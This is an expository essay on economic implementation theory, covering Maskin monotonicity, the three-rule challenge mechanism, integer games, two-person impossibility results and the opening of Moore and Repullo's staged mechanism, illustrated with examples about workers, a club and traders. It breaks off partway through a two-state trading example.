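# Implementing social choice correspondences: challenge stages, equilibrium refinements and the problem of unwanted equilibria

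## What it means to implement a set of acceptable outcomes

Implementation theory studies how to reach a social goal when the people affected by a decision know something that the person writing the rules does not. It is part of mechanism design, which *Mechanism Design*, Maskin's Nobel lecture (2007), describes as the "engineering" side of economic theory. A mechanism designer starts from the desired results and looks for an institution that would produce them, whereas most economists start from an institution and predict its results.

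An outcome is a possible decision, such as a candidate, a price and a quantity, or a bridge and the taxes that pay for it. A state is a full description of what matters for the choice, above all how each participant ranks the outcomes. A social choice function assigns one acceptable outcome to each state, while a social choice correspondence assigns a non-empty set of acceptable outcomes. A mechanism consists of the messages or moves open to each participant and a rule that turns their choices into an outcome.

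The designer must choose one mechanism before learning the state, and it has to work in every state. It is not obvious that this is possible, so Maskin's lecture opens with a small example. An energy authority must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. They care mostly about the present in state 1 and mostly about the future in state 2, so their rankings of the fuels differ between the states.

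| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| 2nd | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| 3rd | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| 4th | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants both consumers to get their first or second choice, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Suppose it asks them for the state and flips a coin when they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always answers "state 2", while Bob always prefers oil, so he always answers "state 1". The authority therefore flips a coin in both states.

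Suppose Alice chooses Top or Bottom while Bob simultaneously chooses Left or Right. Top and Left give oil, Top and Right coal, Bottom and Left nuclear, and Bottom and Right gas. In state 1, Bob prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas, so he does better with Left whatever Alice does. Alice, expecting Left, picks Top, and the outcome is oil. In state 2, Alice prefers nuclear to oil and gas to coal, so she does better with Bottom whatever Bob does. Bob, expecting Bottom, picks Right, and the outcome is gas. The authority gets the right fuel in both states, although neither person reports the state. Each pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium in its state, meaning that neither person could gain by changing their own choice alone.

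### Who knows the state

Alice and Bob both know the state, but the authority does not. Economists call this complete information, meaning that every participant knows the state, knows that the others know it, and so on. This assumption is rather unrealistic for a government and its citizens, but it is more believable when there is no outside planner.

*Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) gives the example of a club writing its constitution. The members choose a voting procedure today for decisions they will make later, once they have learned one another's preferences. A clause specifying which decision should follow from which preferences would be unenforceable, because a court could not observe the preferences. The state (here, the members' preferences) is observable by the members but not verifiable by outsiders. A court can see whether a member voted and can penalise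 one who did not, so the club can enforce a mechanism even though it cannot enforce the underlying rule.

The parties also cannot always leave the matter to later bargaining. Two firms that trade with each other might well reach a sensible deal once they know costs and demand, but by then it is too late to share risks or to reward investments that each had to make in advance. *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Serrano, 2003) gives a household example in which a home owner and a contractor both know how many days the plumber failed to turn up, but a judge will never know.

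### The definitions in symbols

The notation follows Maskin and Sjostrom's *Implementation Theory* (2002), with small changes. There are participants 1 to n, a set A of outcomes and a set Θ of states. Participant i gets payoff uᵢ(a, θ) from outcome a in state θ. A correspondence F assigns to each state θ a non-empty set F(θ) of outcomes in A. If F(θ) has exactly one member for every θ, F is a social choice function, written f. A mechanism is a pair (M, h), where M is the set of message profiles m = (m₁, …, mₙ) and h assigns an outcome h(m) to each profile. Each participant i picks the message mᵢ from a set Mᵢ.

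The lower contour set collects the outcomes that a participant finds no better than a given one:

Lᵢ(a, θ) = {b in A : uᵢ(a, θ) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ)}

Alice's lower contour set for oil contains oil, coal and nuclear in state 1, but only oil in state 2, where oil is her last choice.

To test for a Nash equilibrium, hold everyone else's messages m₋ᵢ fixed and let participant i run through every message in Mᵢ. The outcomes that i can bring about in this way form the set h(Mᵢ, m₋ᵢ). The profile m is a Nash equilibrium in state θ when, for every i,

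h(Mᵢ, m₋ᵢ) ⊆ Lᵢ(h(m), θ)

so that nothing within i's reach is better for i than what i already has. The state enters this condition only through the lower contour sets. A change of state can therefore break an equilibrium only by lifting some reachable outcome above the current one in somebody's ranking, which is the fact behind Maskin monotonicity.

Write NE(θ) for the set of outcomes that arise in Nash equilibrium in state θ. Three standards of success are in use.

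| Standard | Condition, for every θ | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Full | NE(θ) = F(θ) | Every acceptable outcome is an equilibrium outcome, and no other outcome is |
| Weak | NE(θ) is non-empty and NE(θ) ⊆ F(θ) | An equilibrium exists and every equilibrium outcome is acceptable, but some acceptable outcomes may never arise |
| Partial | NE(θ) and F(θ) share at least one outcome | Some equilibrium gives an acceptable outcome, and others may not |

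*Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin, 1998) uses the full standard, which remains the usual one. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (Savva, Lombardi and Jain, 2026) still defines implementation as an exact match between the two sets. The names for the other standards vary more between papers. *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1979) uses "implement", without a qualifier, for the weak standard. Serrano treats "partial" and "weak" as synonyms, and *Complexity of Strong Implementability* (2009) uses "weak" for the standard listed as partial in the table.

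### Why asking for the truth fails

When every participant knows the whole state, the designer can ask all of them to report it and compare their answers.

Take a manager and a team, a setting that Moore and Repullo mention, and put some numbers on it. Three workers, Ann, Ben and Cleo, know whether a job is easy or hard. The manager does not, and wants a high quota if it is easy and a low quota if it is hard. Each worker's payoff is a wage of 10 less the cost of effort:

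| | Job is easy | Job is hard |
|---|---|---|
| High quota | 8 | 4 |
| Low quota | 9 | 7 |

The manager asks each worker which state it is and follows the majority. Suppose the job is easy. If all three report "easy", they get the high quota and 8 each. If one of them, say Ann, switched to "hard", the other two would outvote her, so truthful reporting is a Nash equilibrium. If all three report "hard", they get the low quota and 9 each, and again no single worker can change the outcome. This is also a Nash equilibrium, but an unwanted one, because the low quota is the wrong outcome when the job is easy.

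The same thing happens when the job is hard. Everyone reporting "hard" is an equilibrium, and each person gets 7. Everyone reporting "easy" is also an equilibrium, even though each person gets only 4, because nobody can do better by changing only their own report.

Whatever the workers want, a unanimous report is an equilibrium, because one worker can't change the outcome when the other two agree. With three or more participants and any number of states, every unanimous report, even a false one, is an equilibrium in every state. Any outcome that the rule prescribes in some state is therefore an equilibrium outcome in all of them.

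The workers' preferences do reveal the state. A worker on the low quota who is offered a high quota with 2 extra in pay accepts if the job is easy (10 against 9) and refuses if it is hard (6 against 7). Serrano shows that if each person's ranking of outcomes were the same in two states, no mechanism could produce different outcomes in those states under any standard notion of equilibrium. Here the rankings do differ, but a majority count of reports does not use that difference.

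According to the revelation principle, if any mechanism implements f, then so does a direct one, in which participants report what they know and truth-telling is an equilibrium. But the direct mechanism achieves only partial implementation. Dasgupta and colleagues construct it by taking a mechanism that works, selecting one of its equilibria for each state, and mapping each reported state to the outcome of the selected equilibrium. This makes truth-telling an equilibrium, but it also removes any messages that nobody sends in equilibrium in the original mechanism. If the availability of those messages made lies unprofitable, the direct mechanism can have other equilibria in which participants lie.

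Moore and Repullo conclude that the principle has "almost no cutting power" under complete information. They describe a mechanism that passes its test for practically any rule, as long as the designer can threaten a bad enough outcome. If all participants report the same state θ, the designer carries out f(θ), and if they disagree, everyone gets the bad outcome. (In the example, the manager could dismiss all three.) Nobody wants to be the only one to dissent, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to report the true state, and also for everyone to report the same false one.

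The lies may not matter, though, because people may tell the truth whenever doing so is an equilibrium. Serrano has some sympathy for this view because truth-telling is "focal", meaning that people naturally expect it of each other, and he cites experimental evidence that participants can learn it. The argument seems fine for some lies. When the job is hard, the shared lie leaves each worker 3 worse off, so it is hard to see why anyone would start telling it. Dasgupta and colleagues give a similar example, in which three voters all prefer b to a, all report the opposite, and get a. This is an equilibrium, but not much of a worry in practice.

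On an easy job, however, the lie gives every worker 9 and the truth gives 8, so if anything is focal for Ann, Ben and Cleo, it is the low quota. Moore and Repullo object that where the designer's aims conflict with those of the participants, the participants may all prefer an untruthful equilibrium, and it is then reasonable to suppose that they will choose it. The majority count makes this worse, since on an easy job reporting "hard" can never hurt Ann and helps her whenever Ben and Cleo split. If the penalty for disagreement is dismissal, that temptation disappears, but three workers who talk beforehand can still agree on "hard", and none of them gains by breaking the agreement. The focal-point defence therefore protects the manager mainly against lies that would not benefit the workers.

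### When several outcomes are acceptable

A second equilibrium outcome is always a failure when the designer is implementing a social choice function, but it may be required when implementing a correspondence. Suppose the club must choose a venue for its dinner, and in the true state both the hall and the garden are acceptable but the cellar is not. Full implementation then requires an equilibrium that results in the hall, another that results in the garden, and none that results in the cellar.

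With a correspondence, truthful reports of the state are no longer enough to determine the outcome. Even when everybody agrees on θ, something still has to decide between hall and garden. In *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025), participants facing a correspondence therefore report both a state and an outcome, and a challenge in such a mechanism has to be directed at the pair.

If the club is content with either venue, a mechanism that always leads to the hall seems sufficient, and there seems to be no need to insist on both. Dasgupta and colleagues stated the planner's basic problem in this weak form, which requires only that at least one equilibrium exist and that every equilibrium outcome be acceptable.

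A mechanism can weakly implement a rule in a way that defeats the rule's purpose. For example, the weak Pareto correspondence accepts every outcome unless some other outcome is strictly better for everybody. If Ann decides alone, her favourite outcome is always acceptable, because nothing is strictly better for her. Dictatorship therefore weakly implements the weak Pareto correspondence, though few people who proposed that rule would have had dictatorship in mind. If Ann prefers the hall and Ben the garden, the whole reason for having a set of acceptable outcomes may be to keep both reachable.

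The other answer is that little is lost by working with the full standard. Maskin and Sjostrom note, following Thomson, that weakly implementing F is the same as fully implementing some smaller correspondence inside F. A designer who does not care about the garden can therefore strike it from the list and apply the full standard to what remains. Whether to strike it depends on what the list is for, which is outside the scope of the theory.

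Correspondences can also avoid an impossibility result that applies to functions. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, participants may rank them in any strict order, and a social choice function selects at least three different outcomes as the state varies. If that function is implementable in Nash equilibrium, it must be dictatorial, meaning that the same person always gets their favourite among the outcomes it ever selects. The weak Pareto correspondence, by contrast, is fully implementable with three or more participants.

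Giving each acceptable outcome its own equilibrium also creates a coordination problem. If Ann plays her part in the equilibrium that leads to the hall while Ben plays his part in the one that leads to the garden, they may get neither and could end up in the cellar. *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design* (Maskin, 2011) illustrates the problem with the Battle of the Sexes. Two players get 2 and 1 if they meet at the first one's favourite place, 1 and 2 if they meet at the second one's, and nothing if they miss each other. The two equilibria are mirror images, so neither stands out. Maskin points out that a designer, unlike nature, can often choose a game with only one equilibrium, but this doesn't help a designer who wants two acceptable outcomes, each with its own equilibrium.

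A designer might try to ensure that participants can safely mix strategies from different equilibria. Dasgupta and colleagues call equilibria interchangeable if, whenever each participant picks a strategy from either of two equilibria, the combination is also an equilibrium. Suppose rankings are strict and one state has an equilibrium leading to a and another leading to a different outcome, b. If Ann alone switches from her strategy in the first equilibrium to her strategy in the second, interchangeability makes the new combination an equilibrium too. Both of her strategies are therefore best replies to the same play by the others, so she must be indifferent between the results. Because rankings are strict, the outcome must still be a. By the same argument, it remains a when Ben and then Cleo switch. But everyone is now playing the second equilibrium, which leads to b, so the two equilibria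 cannot both exist. With strict rankings, the rule can therefore have only one acceptable outcome per state. If there are also at least three outcomes, and the participants can secure any of them by agreeing on it, the dictatorship result applies again.

Full implementation therefore guarantees an outcome in F(θ) only if the participants reach an equilibrium, which requires each of them to predict correctly what the others will do. Participants may also randomise. *Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium* (Mezzetti and Renou, 2010) would count an acceptable outcome as implemented even if it arises only as one possible result of a mixed equilibrium.

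Most of the theory leaves the difficulty of coordinating among acceptable outcomes unresolved and is aimed at removing lies that participants tell in common. There are two ways to remove them. The first is to add moves that let a participant overturn a lie, and that benefit the participant if the report is false but hurt them if it is true. The offer of a high quota with 2 extra in pay is one such move. The second is to adopt a stricter notion of equilibrium, such as subgame perfection, to rule out lies that rest on a threat nobody would carry out or a message nobody has good reason to send.

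## Maskin's one-stage mechanism

A shared lie can survive a majority count because no single participant can change the outcome. Eric Maskin's mechanism, which he circulated in a 1977 working paper, lets one participant do so. Anyone who dissents from an otherwise unanimous report may propose a different outcome, and gets it if they would not prefer it to the original outcome were the report true. Everyone sends one message at the same time, so there is no second stage. Maskin showed that with three or more participants, a mechanism of this kind fully implements any correspondence that satisfies monotonicity and no veto power. The 1977 version lacked a complete proof. Other economists supplied several in the 1980s, and the paper was not published in a journal until 1999.

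### Monotonicity

A correspondence F is Maskin monotonic if an acceptable outcome stays acceptable whenever it has not fallen in anyone's ranking. In symbols, for any states θ and θ′ and any a in F(θ),

if Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every participant i, then a is in F(θ′).

The inclusion means that every outcome i considers no better than a in θ is also no better than a for i in θ′. How i ranks the other outcomes relative to one another may change.

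No mechanism can do without this condition. Suppose (M, h) implements F, and take an outcome a in F(θ). Some message profile m is then a Nash equilibrium in θ with h(m) = a, so everything that i can reach by changing messages lies in Lᵢ(a, θ). If a has not fallen for anyone between θ and θ′, then

h(Mᵢ, m₋ᵢ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every i.

So m is also an equilibrium in θ′. Its outcome is still a, and because the mechanism implements F, a must be in F(θ′).

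The condition can also be read backwards. If a is acceptable in θ but not in θ′, there must be a participant i and an outcome b with

uᵢ(a, θ) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ) and uᵢ(b, θ′) > uᵢ(a, θ′).

This participant is called the test agent, and *a* and *b* are the test pair. The test agent's choice between *a* and *b* shows which of the two states is true. Monotonicity requires more than just any change in somebody's ranking, because one member of the pair has to be *a* itself.

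The manager's rule from the previous section fails the test if the only outcomes are the high and the low quota. The workers prefer the low quota in both states, so the high quota does not fall in their ranking when an easy job becomes a hard one, yet it stops being acceptable. The rule passes if pay can also vary. On an easy job, a worker values the high quota at 8 and the low quota with 2 less in pay at 7. On a hard job, the values are 4 and 5, so the high quota has fallen below that alternative. Similarly, when a hard job becomes an easy one, the low quota falls below the high quota with 2 extra in pay.

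### The three rules

Each participant announces an outcome, a state and a non-negative integer. In the version that Serrano presents, the outcome then follows from three rules:

1. **Agreement.** If everyone sends (a, θ, 0), and a is in F(θ), the outcome is a.
2. **One dissenter.** If everyone except participant i sends (a, θ, 0), with a in F(θ), and i sends a different message that proposes b, the outcome is b if b is in Lᵢ(a, θ). Otherwise it is a.
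3. **Integer game.** In all other cases, whoever names the highest integer gets the outcome they proposed. Ties go to the participant who comes first in a fixed order.

Maskin and Sjostrom use a modulo game in place of the integer game. Each of the n participants, numbered 1 to n, names a number from 1 to n. The total is divided by n, and the remainder is the winner's number, with 0 standing for participant n. If three participants name 1, 3 and 3, the total is 7, the remainder is 1, and participant 1 wins. Any participant who knew what the others had named could win by naming the right number.

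Rule 2 already serves as a challenge. Suppose the job is easy, but Ann, Ben and Cleo have agreed to report that it is hard so that they get the low quota. Ann can dissent by proposing a high quota for herself with 2 extra in pay, the offer that a worker accepts only if the job is easy. Since the others have reported a hard job, the rule grants her proposal, and she is better off. Ben and Cleo have the same incentive to dissent, so the agreement, which was an equilibrium under a majority count, no longer is one.

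Ann can challenge the report without persuading anyone that it is false. When she dissents, the manager ignores the state she names and checks only the outcome she proposes against the preferences the other two reported for her. The permitted proposals are exactly those that would not benefit her if the report were honest, so she can't gain by challenging an honest report.

### Why the other equilibria disappear

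The proof needs the second condition, no veto power, which requires a correspondence to accept every outcome that all participants, or all but one, rank first (ties allowed). Let θ be the true state, and suppose there are at least three participants.

Every acceptable outcome arises in some equilibrium. Suppose the true state is θ and a is in F(θ). If everyone sends (a, θ, 0), the outcome is a. Anyone who changes their message becomes the lone dissenter and can obtain only outcomes in their lower contour set at a. Since the reported state is the true one, none of them is better for that person than a.

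For the converse, take any equilibrium in θ and suppose first that everyone has sent (a, θ′, 0), where θ′ may be false. By dissenting, participant i could have had any outcome in Lᵢ(a, θ′). Nobody wanted to, so in the true state none of those outcomes is better for i than a:

Lᵢ(a, θ′) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ) for every i.

This is the hypothesis of monotonicity, with θ′ as the starting state, so a is in F(θ). The participants may have lied about the state, but the outcome is still one that F selects in the true state.

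Suppose instead that there is one dissenter. Each of the others could break up the agreement and start the integer game by naming an integer higher than everyone else's, which would win them their favourite outcome. In equilibrium, nobody gains by doing this, so at least n − 1 people must already rank the current outcome first, and the no-veto-power condition makes it acceptable. In any wider disagreement, all n participants could win in the same way, so the same reasoning applies.

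### An example with three outcomes

The weak Pareto correspondence accepts an outcome unless another is strictly better for everybody. It is monotonic because, if a is acceptable, then for each rival b somebody finds a at least as good as b, and that person still does if a does not fall in their ranking. It also satisfies no veto power, because nothing is strictly better than a for a person who ranks a first.

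Ann, Ben and Cleo must choose among a, b and c. Their true rankings are:

- Ann: a > b > c
- Ben: b > a > c
- Cleo: a > b > c

a and b are acceptable, but c is not, because everyone prefers a to c. The table shows what each person can obtain when the other two stick to a common report.

| Common report | Ann can get | Ben can get | Cleo can get | Who gains by dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, with the true rankings | a, b, c | a, c | a, b, c | Nobody |
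| b, with the true rankings | b, c | a, b, c | b, c | Nobody |
| c, with Cleo's ranking given as c > a > b | c | c | a, b, c | Cleo |

In the equilibrium for a, Ben prefers b. He can propose b, but the outcome stays a because he would prefer b even if the report were true. Ann and Cleo are in the same position in the equilibrium for b.

The false report in the last row makes c look acceptable by ranking it as Cleo's favourite. The report puts c at the bottom of Ann's and Ben's rankings, so they have no permitted proposals. But Cleo can propose a. The rule allows this because a is worse for her than c according to the report, and she is in fact better off with a.

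Every other lie in support of c fails for the same reason. If c is acceptable in the reported state, somebody in that state must find c at least as good as a. That person may propose a, and everyone actually prefers a to c. Disagreement cannot lead to c either, because nobody ranks it first.

False reports can be equilibria. If all three name a but misreport Ann's ranking as a > c > b, nobody gains by dissenting, and the outcome is still a. The mechanism therefore implements the correspondence even though agents don't always report truthfully in equilibrium.

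### Why single-valued rules do so much worse

As the previous section mentioned, a monotonic function on the domain of all strict rankings must be dictatorial if it takes three or more values. The proof shows what changes when the rule may accept a set of outcomes. Serrano proves the result for a monotonic function f that picks an outcome whenever everybody ranks it first.

We start with everyone ranking a first and b last, so f picks a. We then go through the participants in order, raising b one place at a time to the top of each ranking. As long as b stays below a, a has not fallen, so f still picks it. When b passes a in someone's ranking, only those two outcomes trade places. f must then pick one of them, because a third outcome would have had the same standing before the swap, and f would have picked it then. By the end everyone ranks b first and f picks b. So there is one participant,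 say Ben, whose swap changes the choice from a to b.

Starting from the rankings just after Ben's swap, we lower a in everyone else's ranking. We put it last for those who come before Ben and just above b, which is at the bottom, for those who come after him. None of this lowers b relative to any other alternative, so f still picks b. We then undo Ben's swap, so that he again ranks a first and b second. The choice must be a or b. It can't be b, because b now stands exactly where it stood in everyone's ranking before Ben's original swap, when f picked a, so f picks a.

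The rest of the argument uses a third outcome, c. If we rearrange the rankings so that everyone puts c above b while a keeps its position, f still picks a. If we then swap a and b for those after Ben, everybody except Ben ranks a last, and f must again pick a or b. If it picked b, raising c to the top of every ranking would not lower b, so f would still pick b although everyone ranked c first. So f picks a when Ben alone ranks it first and all the others rank it last. Any other state in which Ben ranks a first is at least as favourable to a, so f picks a there too. We can find such a person for every outcome in the same way, and it must always be Ben, since two such people could each put a different outcome first.

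Under the weak Pareto correspondence there is no Ben. When the first participant raises b above a, b becomes acceptable and a remains so. Only when the last participant does the same does a drop out. The entry of b and the exit of a occur at different people, whereas a function has to make both happen at once. (With only two outcomes the proof has no c to work with, and majority rule among an odd number of voters is monotonic without being dictatorial.)

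Maskin and Sjostrom note that if participants may have any rankings, including ties, a monotonic function must be constant. If it picked a in one state and b in another, monotonicity would require it to pick both in a state where everyone ranks the two equal first, but a function can pick only one. Some correspondences also fail to be monotonic on this domain. The strict version of Pareto optimality rejects a if some b is better for one person and no worse for anyone. Suppose Ann prefers a to b, everyone else prefers b, and a is acceptable. If Ann becomes indifferent between the two, a has not fallen below anything in her ranking, so monotonicity requires that it still be chosen. The strict version now rejects a, however, because b is better for everyone else and no worse for Ann.

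### Voting rules and the largest monotonic part

When F is not monotonic, a designer may settle for weak implementation and look for a monotonic correspondence inside F. Let F*(θ) be the set of outcomes that F accepts in θ and in every other state where they have not fallen in anyone's ranking relative to θ. If F*(θ) is non-empty in every state, F* is the largest monotonic correspondence inside F. If F*(θ) is empty in even one state, F contains no monotonic correspondence, and no mechanism implements F even weakly. When there are at least three participants and F satisfies no veto power, non-emptiness in every state is also sufficient for weak implementation, because F* then satisfies no veto power too and Maskin's mechanism implements it.

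Several familiar voting rules fail this weaker test. Consider seven voters, two of whom change their minds about b and c:

| Number of voters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a > b > c | a > b > c |
| 2 | a > c > b | a > c > b |
| 2 | b > a > c | b > a > c |
| 2 | c > b > a | b > c > a |

The outcome a has not fallen in anyone's ranking. Under plurality rule, which counts first places, a wins by 3 votes to 2 and 2 before the change, and b wins by 4 to 3 after it. Under the Borda rule, which gives 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, a leads b by 15 to 14 before the change and trails by 15 to 16 after it. Under both rules, a was the only acceptable outcome at the first set of rankings, so F* is empty there.

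Copeland's rule scores each outcome by its majority wins and losses against the others. The three outcomes start out tied (b beats a, a beats c and c beats b), but after the change b beats both rivals, so a drops out. The other two can also drop out without falling in any voter's ranking. If the voters with a > c > b move c to first place, c beats both rivals and b drops out. If those with b > a > c swap a and b, a beats both rivals and c drops out. F* is therefore empty here as well. Maskin and Sjostrom state the general result that, with three or more outcomes, none of these three rules is even weakly implementable in Nash equilibrium. All three depend on how the losing outcomes compare with each other, but a change in that comparison cannot break an equilibrium that supports a.

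### Awkward outcomes

Monotonicity is necessary for implementation. With three or more participants, monotonicity and no veto power are together sufficient, and in many economic settings monotonicity alone is enough. If there is a private good such as money, n − 1 people never share a favourite outcome, because each wants more for themselves, so no veto power holds vacuously. The rule that selects competitive-market allocations is monotonic provided everyone ends up with some of every good. It can fail to be monotonic when somebody consumes none of a good, because a change in preferences over bundles larger than the economy can supply may mean that an allocation is no longer a market equilibrium, even though nobody's ranking of the feasible outcomes has changed.

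In other cases, a rule may be meant to give members a veto. Suppose the club will move its dinner only to a venue that every member likes at least as well as the present one. If two of the three members rank the garden first and the third prefers to stay put, the club cannot choose the garden, which violates the no-veto-power condition. The rule is still implementable. Monotonicity alone, however, is not always sufficient for implementation.

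Certain permitted challenges cause the problem. *The Theory of Implementation in Nash Equilibrium* (Maskin 1985) gives an example that Maskin and Sjostrom later worked through. Three people with strict rankings choose among a, b and c. The rule accepts either a or b, whichever of the two a majority prefers, and accepts c only if everyone ranks it first.

Suppose that in state θ Ben ranks b > a > c, while Ann and Cleo prefer a to b, so only a is acceptable. If Ann and Cleo report a and θ, Ben may propose c, which lies in his lower contour set. Now suppose that in the true state Ben ranks b > c > a and the other two rank c first. Ann and Cleo still report a and θ, and Ben proposes c and gets it. He prefers c to a, the only other outcome open to him, and Ann and Cleo get their favourite, so nobody wants to deviate. The challenge has created an unwanted equilibrium, because Ben does not rank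 c first and c is therefore unacceptable.

An outcome in i's lower contour set at a is "awkward", as c is here, if in some other state i ranks it first in that set, everybody else ranks it first among all outcomes, and F does not accept it. The remedy is to remove awkward outcomes from the list of permitted proposals. In the example, this leaves Ben with no challenge against a in θ, but the remaining challenges are enough to eliminate the harmful lies, and the rule is implementable.

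In general, the designer has to check that enough challenges remain after outcomes are struck out, and removing some outcomes can make others awkward too. Moore and Repullo found the exact condition in 1990, and Sjostrom gave an equivalent one in 1991 with a procedure for checking it. When there are three or more participants who may have any strict ranking, monotonicity is both necessary and sufficient if its definition uses the shortened lists instead of the lower contour sets.

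Danilov's 1992 condition keeps an outcome c on i's list at a in θ only if c is acceptable in some state θ″ where Lᵢ(c, θ″) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ). In the example, c is acceptable only when Ben ranks it above everything else, including b. Since b is not in his lower contour set at a, c is removed from his list. F is "essentially monotonic" if it passes the monotonicity test with these lists. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) credits Danilov with a complete characterisation for three or more participants. Maskin and Sjostrom say more cautiously that the condition is always sufficient with three or more participants, but necessary only if the range of possible preferences is large enough, as it is when every strict ranking can occur.

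Another approach is to enlarge the mechanism. *Nash implementation without no-veto power* (Benoît and Ok, 2008) allows the designer to give awards or use random outcomes when participants disagree. With at least three participants, monotonicity alone is then necessary and sufficient for implementation. An unwanted equilibrium in which participants disagree requires all of them to be content with the outcome, and the prospect of an award can give one of them a reason to deviate. In equilibrium, nobody receives an award and the outcome is not random. The designer must still be able to pay an award if one is due, which may be hard to promise without funds.

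### Two participants

With three people, the designer can identify a lone dissenter because the other two agree. If there are only two people and they disagree, the designer cannot tell which of them is departing from the truth, so rule 2 cannot be applied.

Disagreement must therefore lead to an outcome that deters both of them. Suppose a is acceptable in θ and a′ in θ′. If Alice plays her part in the equilibrium for θ while Bob plays his in the equilibrium for θ′, some outcome b results. Alice must not want to bring b about when the state is θ′, and Bob must not want to when it is θ:

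u_Alice(a′, θ′) ≥ u_Alice(b, θ′) and u_Bob(a, θ) ≥ u_Bob(b, θ).

The energy authority's table in the previous section meets this requirement. If Alice plays Top, her strategy for state 1, and Bob plays Right, his strategy for state 2, the outcome is coal, which Alice likes less than gas in state 2 and Bob likes less than oil in state 1. Nuclear power is the outcome for the opposite mismatch and meets the requirement in the same way.

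In an exchange economy, the designer can easily deter both people by giving them nothing. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a mechanism that uses this threat to implement any monotonic correspondence for two traders, provided the correspondence never assigns either of them an empty bundle. This is encouraging for contracts between two firms, or between a home owner and a contractor, but it relies on the parties letting the goods go to waste after a disagreement.

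If every strict ranking is possible, the news is bad. Maskin, and separately Hurwicz and Schmeidler, proved that any weakly Pareto optimal correspondence that is implementable for two people must be dictatorial. The argument is short:

- For each outcome a, at least one of the two people can always obtain it, whatever the other does. Otherwise there is a pair of messages from which neither can reach a. Call its outcome x. If both rank a first and x second, this pair is an equilibrium, although both would prefer a.
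- The same person must have this power over every outcome. If Alice could always obtain a and Bob could always obtain b, there would be no equilibrium when Alice ranks a first and Bob ranks b first.

The weak Pareto correspondence, which Maskin's mechanism implements for three people, thus cannot be implemented for two. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) says that "Two-person implementation is hard" and gives an example in which the two-person compromise rule it studies violates monotonicity. Moore and Repullo (1990) and Dutta and Sen (1991) found exact conditions for implementation with two people.

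### The trouble with integer games

The integer game determines the outcome when reports conflict, although nobody needs to announce a positive integer in the equilibria that the designer wants. Suppose the designer instead used a fixed outcome c for such conflicts, and four participants sent four different reports. One person who changed their message could bring at most two people into agreement, and the dissenter rule requires three, so nobody could get away from c. It would be an equilibrium outcome in every state. The integer game prevents this by letting anyone who dislikes the result overturn it.

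The drawback is that the integer game has no pure equilibrium when Ann and Ben want different outcomes. Whoever named the smaller integer would have done better by naming a larger one, and there is no largest integer. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux mention the name "tail-chasing mechanisms" for such devices and consider them unappealing, citing Matthew Jackson's 1992 critique.

The complaint seems fair. People can end up in a situation even if it has no equilibrium. In an integer game, Ann and Ben would have to write down some number, and the theory does not predict which. The winner could then impose any outcome on the rest. A modulo game at least has finitely many messages, but best responses still cycle, and participants who randomise over their numbers can settle into an unwanted mixed equilibrium.

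Serrano defends integer games as a method of proof. The theorem is about which rules are implementable, and a single construction that covers all of them is bound to be abstract. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) likewise describes Maskin as looking for a "highly general mechanism" that would work in any setting. A designer with a particular problem can usually find a better mechanism. For competitive markets, for example, Hurwicz and Schmeidler each constructed a mechanism in which traders propose prices and quantities, although out of equilibrium the proposals can add up to more goods than exist.

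This defence supports the theorem more than the mechanism. The proof that monotonicity is necessary covers every possible set of rules, so neither that result nor the failure of plurality and Borda depends on integer games. The objection applies to the sufficiency half, where the construction shows that an equilibrium analysis does not rule a correspondence out, but does not show how to run it. When participants can make money transfers, the integer game is unnecessary. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* gives a finite mechanism for every monotonic correspondence, and nobody pays anything in equilibrium.

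## The three-stage challenge mechanism of Moore and Repullo

Maskin's mechanism cannot implement rules that are not monotonic, some of which are quite ordinary. Moore and Repullo give the example of a bridge that serves many households. In one state, each household would pay up to 1 for it. In another, the first household would pay up to 100 and the rest still only 1. If the bridge costs less than the number of households, it is worth building in both states, and it seems natural to ask the first household for more in the second state. But the bridge with its original contributions has not fallen in anyone's ranking, so monotonicity requires the same contributions in both. Moore and Repullo avoid this restriction by having participants move in stages and by adopting a stricter notion of equilibrium.

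### Subgame perfection

When a mechanism has stages, a strategy specifies what a participant would do at every point where they might have to move, including points that play never reaches. Nash equilibrium allows any plan for the unreached points, because those parts of a strategy do not affect the outcome. They can still work as threats that influence what other participants do.

A subgame is the rest of the game from any point at which everyone knows the moves so far. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of plans that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, whether or not play reaches it. This rules out empty threats, because a participant must have no better move than carrying out the threat when the time comes. If participants move one at a time, we can find the equilibrium by backward induction, working out what the last mover would do, then what the person before them would do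 knowing this, and so on back to the start.

### An example with two states

In Moore and Repullo's opening example, two people trade two goods. Call them Alice and Bob. In state C both have Cobb–Douglas preferences, so each will give up some of one good for enough of the other. In state L both have Leontief preferences, so they want the goods in fixed proportions. The rule selects the allocation f(C) in state C and f(L) in state L. The mechanism also uses two other allocations, x and y:

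1. Alice announces L or C. If she announces L, play ends with f(L).
2. If she announces C, Bob either agrees, which ends play with f(C), or challenges.
3. If Bob challenges, Alice chooses x or y, and play ends with her choice.

The payoffs below are an illustration. They rank the outcomes in the way the argument needs.

| | f(C) | f(L) | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, state C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
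| Alice, state L | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob, both states | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the state is C. At the last stage Alice would choose x, which gives her 1 instead of 0. Bob would then get 0 from a challenge and 1 from agreeing, so he agrees. Alice therefore gets 3 if she announces C and 2 if she announces L. She announces C, and the outcome is f(C).

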